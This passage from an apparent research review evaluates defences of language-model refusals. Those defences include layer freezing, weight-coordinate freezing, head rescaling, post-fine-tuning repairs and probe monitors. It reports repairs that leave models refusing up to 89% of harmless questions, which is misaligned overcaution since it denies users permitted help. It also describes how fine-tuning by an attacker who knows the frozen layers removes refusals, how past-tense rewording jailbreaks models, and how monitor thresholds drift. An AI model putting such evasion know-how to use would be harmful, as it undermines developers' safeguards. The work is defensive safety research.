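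Lee and colleagues ran the most demanding test, in which the person fine-tuning the model wants to remove its refusals and knows which layers are frozen. They fine-tuned six models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. They then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same text, copying the original's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at one layer for every token. Copying at a shallow layer had little effect, but refusal returned quite suddenly beyond a certain depth, about layer 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

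Lee and colleagues next took a fresh copy of each model, froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. With 100 harmful examples, Llama refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% before, and none of the six models refused more than 3%. The depth at which refusal returned in Llama had moved to layer 27 or 28. The frozen layers were identical to the original's, but fine-tuning had changed the later layers so that the model complied anyway. Freezing can therefore fail even when the protected parts stay the same.

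The intervention did help when there was less harmful data. Llama still refused harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples, but had mostly stopped by 25. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned its new task, but with 15 it refused only 8–14%. The intervention would therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not a developer whose customer can choose to include more.

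Counting refusals also captured only part of the effect. A separate model judged fewer answers unsafe after freezing. For OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rated 23–63% of answers unsafe, compared with 89–95% after the same fine-tuning without freezing. Across the six models, 30% of answers contained no recognised refusal phrase but were rated safe, up from 7%. Two-thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning.

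### Why the freezing studies disagree

The amount of fine-tuning explains part of the disagreement. Wei et al. and Lee et al. both found some protection with ten fine-tuning examples and little or none with 50 or more. But Kim et al. still found a large benefit after training for three full passes through their task data.

The kind of data probably matters as well. Wei and colleagues used general instructions, each followed by a helpful answer, which may teach a model to comply with any request. Kim and colleagues mostly used school mathematics and exam questions, which give much less practice in complying. Their fine-tuning also seems to have done less damage. Even with the method that had the highest average attack rate in their comparison, Llama-2-7B-chat refused every plain harmful request and failed only on jailbreaks. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the same model answered 94% of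 plain harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 general instructions. Freezing may be enough to limit accidental drift but not to stop a model from learning a new way to comply.

Some of the benefit may come from freezing half of the model, whichever weights those are, because that limits how far the model can change. Lee and colleagues checked this with a control that froze the same number of layers elsewhere. For four models, they used the middle layers published in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Refusal fell to between 0 and 19%, and they could not distinguish the published layers from the control in any of the four.

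A comparison by Kim and colleagues also seems to count against freezing safety neurons. They reran a method called SN-Tune and found an attack rate of 27% on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 21% for unrestricted fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 54% and 9%. Freezing neurons alone should not make a model so much less safe than leaving them free, so another step in the method or the training settings may be responsible. Kim and colleagues were also testing SN-Tune as a rival to their own method.

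That method, WSR-Tune, starts from the idea that safety looks scattered only because researchers describe it one weight at a time. It rewrites each weight matrix *W* in new coordinates:

*W̃* = *WU*

The columns of *U* are the main directions of the model's activations on harmful requests followed by refusals. Each number in *W̃* therefore combines many of the original weights. The method freezes the numbers that most affect refusals and trains the others. In the first experiment, the attack rate was 15% with a tenth of these numbers frozen, compared with 34% with a tenth of the original weights frozen.

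The advantage was smaller in a second comparison, on Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing important weights | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing in the new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Here most of the improvement came from freezing, and only 2.3 points came from the coordinates. Freezing 1% of the new numbers also worked as well as freezing 10%. That could mean that safety is very concentrated in these coordinates, or that training in them does less damage no matter which numbers are frozen. Freezing a random 1% would distinguish between these explanations.

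### Rescaling chosen heads

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer if the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair this one failure. Changing the tense worked for 42% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B. They traced circuits for requests where it worked and for requests where it didn't, then selected the 11 attention heads that appeared only in the circuits for requests where it worked.

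Setting those heads to zero reduced the success rate to 29%. Learning a separate multiplier for each number in a head's output reduced it to 13%, but also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.2% to 64.3%. Finally, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to refuse while the multipliers were in place, then removed them. The success rate fell to 8% and the general-knowledge score recovered, but the model refused 67% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 29%.

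The multipliers rely on the same heads causing the failure every time. The final version relies on this only during training, because the finished model has no multipliers and the repair is spread through its ordinary weights.

Park and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on ten heads from outside the circuits. This reduced the attack's success rate even further, to 5%, but the model then refused 89% of the harmless questions. So choosing the right heads wasn't necessary for stopping the attack. It may have led to fewer needless refusals, but the comparison isn't exact because the two versions also differ in how strongly they suppress the attack.

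The researchers then tested the repaired model on two other kinds of jailbreak. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for jailbreaks that add a computer-generated string to the request, and from 30% to 15% for those that rewrite the request in formal logic. The repair may generalise, but a model that refuses two-thirds of harmless borderline questions would probably resist many attacks through caution alone. They did not test conversations with several turns or look separately at later parts of an answer.

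The heads themselves did not generalise well across attacks. Separate searches for the heads behind the other two attacks found four and two heads, and only one of those six was among the original 11. A list of heads can also become outdated as soon as a developer uses it to repair a model. When Park and colleagues repeated the search on the repaired model, the circuit for past-tense attacks contained only one of the original 11 heads, along with two new ones.

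### Repairs and monitors after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning has already damaged a model's safety, a developer can try to restore the old mechanism. *NeST* (2026) identified safety neurons in base models and reused the same lists on ten versions that other developers had adapted to new tasks. Adaptation had raised the average attack rate from 44.5% to 53.8%, and briefly retraining the listed neurons restored safety in all ten. This suggests a list can remain useful after ordinary fine-tuning. But retraining can give neurons a new role, so the result doesn't show that they still had their old one beforehand.

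Lee and colleagues tried a repair that needs no list of neurons. They took the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights and removed its two largest components, which undid the main part of the change. After short fine-tuning runs, this restored refusal to 76–100% in four models. In Llama, the repair recovered about a third of the original refusal rate when fine-tuning ran for eight passes instead of three, and none of it when an attacker had prepared for the repair.

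Steering depends on a direction keeping both its meaning and its effect. Lampinen and colleagues saw a direction's effect reverse within one conversation, and fine-tuning can also weaken the effect. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in the damaged Llama model by copying the entire residual stream, but writing the original refusal direction back in restored little of it.

Monitors fared better, although their alarm thresholds often stopped working. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each original model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 75–99.5% of the time. But the scores had shifted, so the original threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting it with harmless prompts alone gave 45–97% accuracy. A developer who keeps using a probe after fine-tuning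 therefore needs to recheck its threshold, even if the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This separation may also depend little on safety training, since it was almost as good in base models without it.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If attackers can get past a few heads, a developer could make refusal depend on many. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* first tested how concentrated refusal is among heads. For each of 50 harmful prompts, it ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction. In Llama-2, some heads ranked near the top for every prompt. Jailbreaks reduced the combined output of the top heads, but their effects on individual heads varied. For example, one attack almost silenced head 1 of layer 12 but made head 15 of layer 16 more active than usual.

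The proposed remedy fine-tunes a model to refuse 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of its attention heads. It also trains the model on harmless instructions with every head on, to preserve its other abilities.

The trained models lost their safety much more gradually when the researchers ablated the top-ranked heads. Four jailbreak methods had produced harmful answers from the original models 38–100% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the four models, but one attack still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen-2. Most test scores changed by less than 2 percentage points. The rate of needless refusals changed by at most 2.4 points and fell slightly in three of the four models.

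These are good results with little downside. However, the comparison is with models that received no extra safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from switching off heads. Measuring that would require a model fine-tuned on the same examples with every head on. The attacks were all prompts, and fine-tuning could still remove refusals from a model that resists them.

Spreading refusal across more of the model makes some other methods harder to use. A search that ablates one head at a time will find less, and a developer who wants to freeze everything that supports refusal would have to freeze more of the model.

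### Training a capability into a known place

The opposite remedy is to decide in advance where a capability will be, so that a developer can delete it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by limiting which weights each training example can change. For instance, examples about a dangerous subject change only a designated part of the network, which the developer removes after training. The experiments used small models, and localization worked even when only some of the relevant examples were labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version to biology knowledge in a small language model. Further training restored the deleted knowledge more slowly than it restored knowledge removed by a standard unlearning method.

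No other part of the model can be able to supply the capability, so the developer controls the training instead of searching the finished model. The designated part doesn't have to be active at every token. The main drawback is that someone has to decide what to remove and label examples of it before training, so developers can't use the method on an existing model. Removing the capability may also remove useful knowledge close to the dangerous subject.

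A developer could use both remedies in the same model, training refusal to be hard to remove and dangerous knowledge to be easy to remove.

### How much of a reply a fixed list has to cover

Suppose a fixed list includes all the heads doing some job at 95% of tokens, and that misses are independent. For a reply of 200 tokens:

chance that the list covers every token = 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

chance that it covers none = 0.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶⁰

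An intervention that has to work at every token would almost always fail somewhere in the reply, while a monitor that only has to detect a problem at one token would almost never miss it.

Misses at different tokens are unlikely to be independent, though. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same sentence and step of an answer, and an unusual request may change which heads matter for the whole reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* also found that safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens, so a list of heads identified at the first token might cover the opening well but the rest of the reply poorly.

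The next table keeps average coverage at 95% but assumes that the list covers or misses whole runs of tokens at a time:

| Length of each run | Chance of covering every token | Chance of covering none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.00004 | 10⁻²⁶⁰ |
| 20 tokens | 0.60 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| The whole reply | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Clustering helps the intervention that needs full coverage and hurts the monitor. In the last row, the monitor misses one reply in 20, however long the replies are. An attacker who finds out which requests the list misses can send only those, and the average miss rate won't apply to them.

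The rapid turnover in copying heads that Lin and colleagues measured suggests short runs, but nobody has made the same measurement for refusal. The true requirements are also probably less extreme than "every token" and "one token". Dangerous instructions may be useless if a few essential steps are missing, so an intervention could succeed without full coverage. A monitor that raises an alarm at a single token needs a very low false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless tokens, it would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 200-token replies.

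### Tests to run before relying on a list

Before relying on a list of parts, a developer should test the intervention in contexts unlike those used to find them. The tests should include long documents, role-play and conversations with several turns, because directions have reversed in such contexts and a new set of short requests would not cover them. They should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because one repair that Lee and colleagues tried restored refusal to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless prompts.

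Later tokens should be scored separately, because a single refusal rate for whole replies can miss cases where a model refuses in its first sentence and then gives the requested instructions anyway. Some of the ablations should also start partway through the reply.

If removing the listed heads has little effect, the developer should try removing them together with their likely substitutes. The equivalent test for freezing is to let someone who knows which weights are frozen train all the others, as Lee and colleagues did.

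Varying the strength of the intervention and of the attack also helps. Ahmad and colleagues showed how misleading a single fixed replacement value can be, and testing only one amount of fine-tuning can mislead too. In Llama, freezing worked against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples but not on 100.

Finally, the developer should repeat the intervention on the same number of random parts from the same layers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used this control after copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, from a model with extra safety training into a version without it. The copied activations closed over 90% of the safety gap between the two models, while activations from random neurons in the same layers did significantly worse. But in another test with random parts, ten random heads stopped the past-tense attack more often than the 11 that Park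 and colleagues had chosen.
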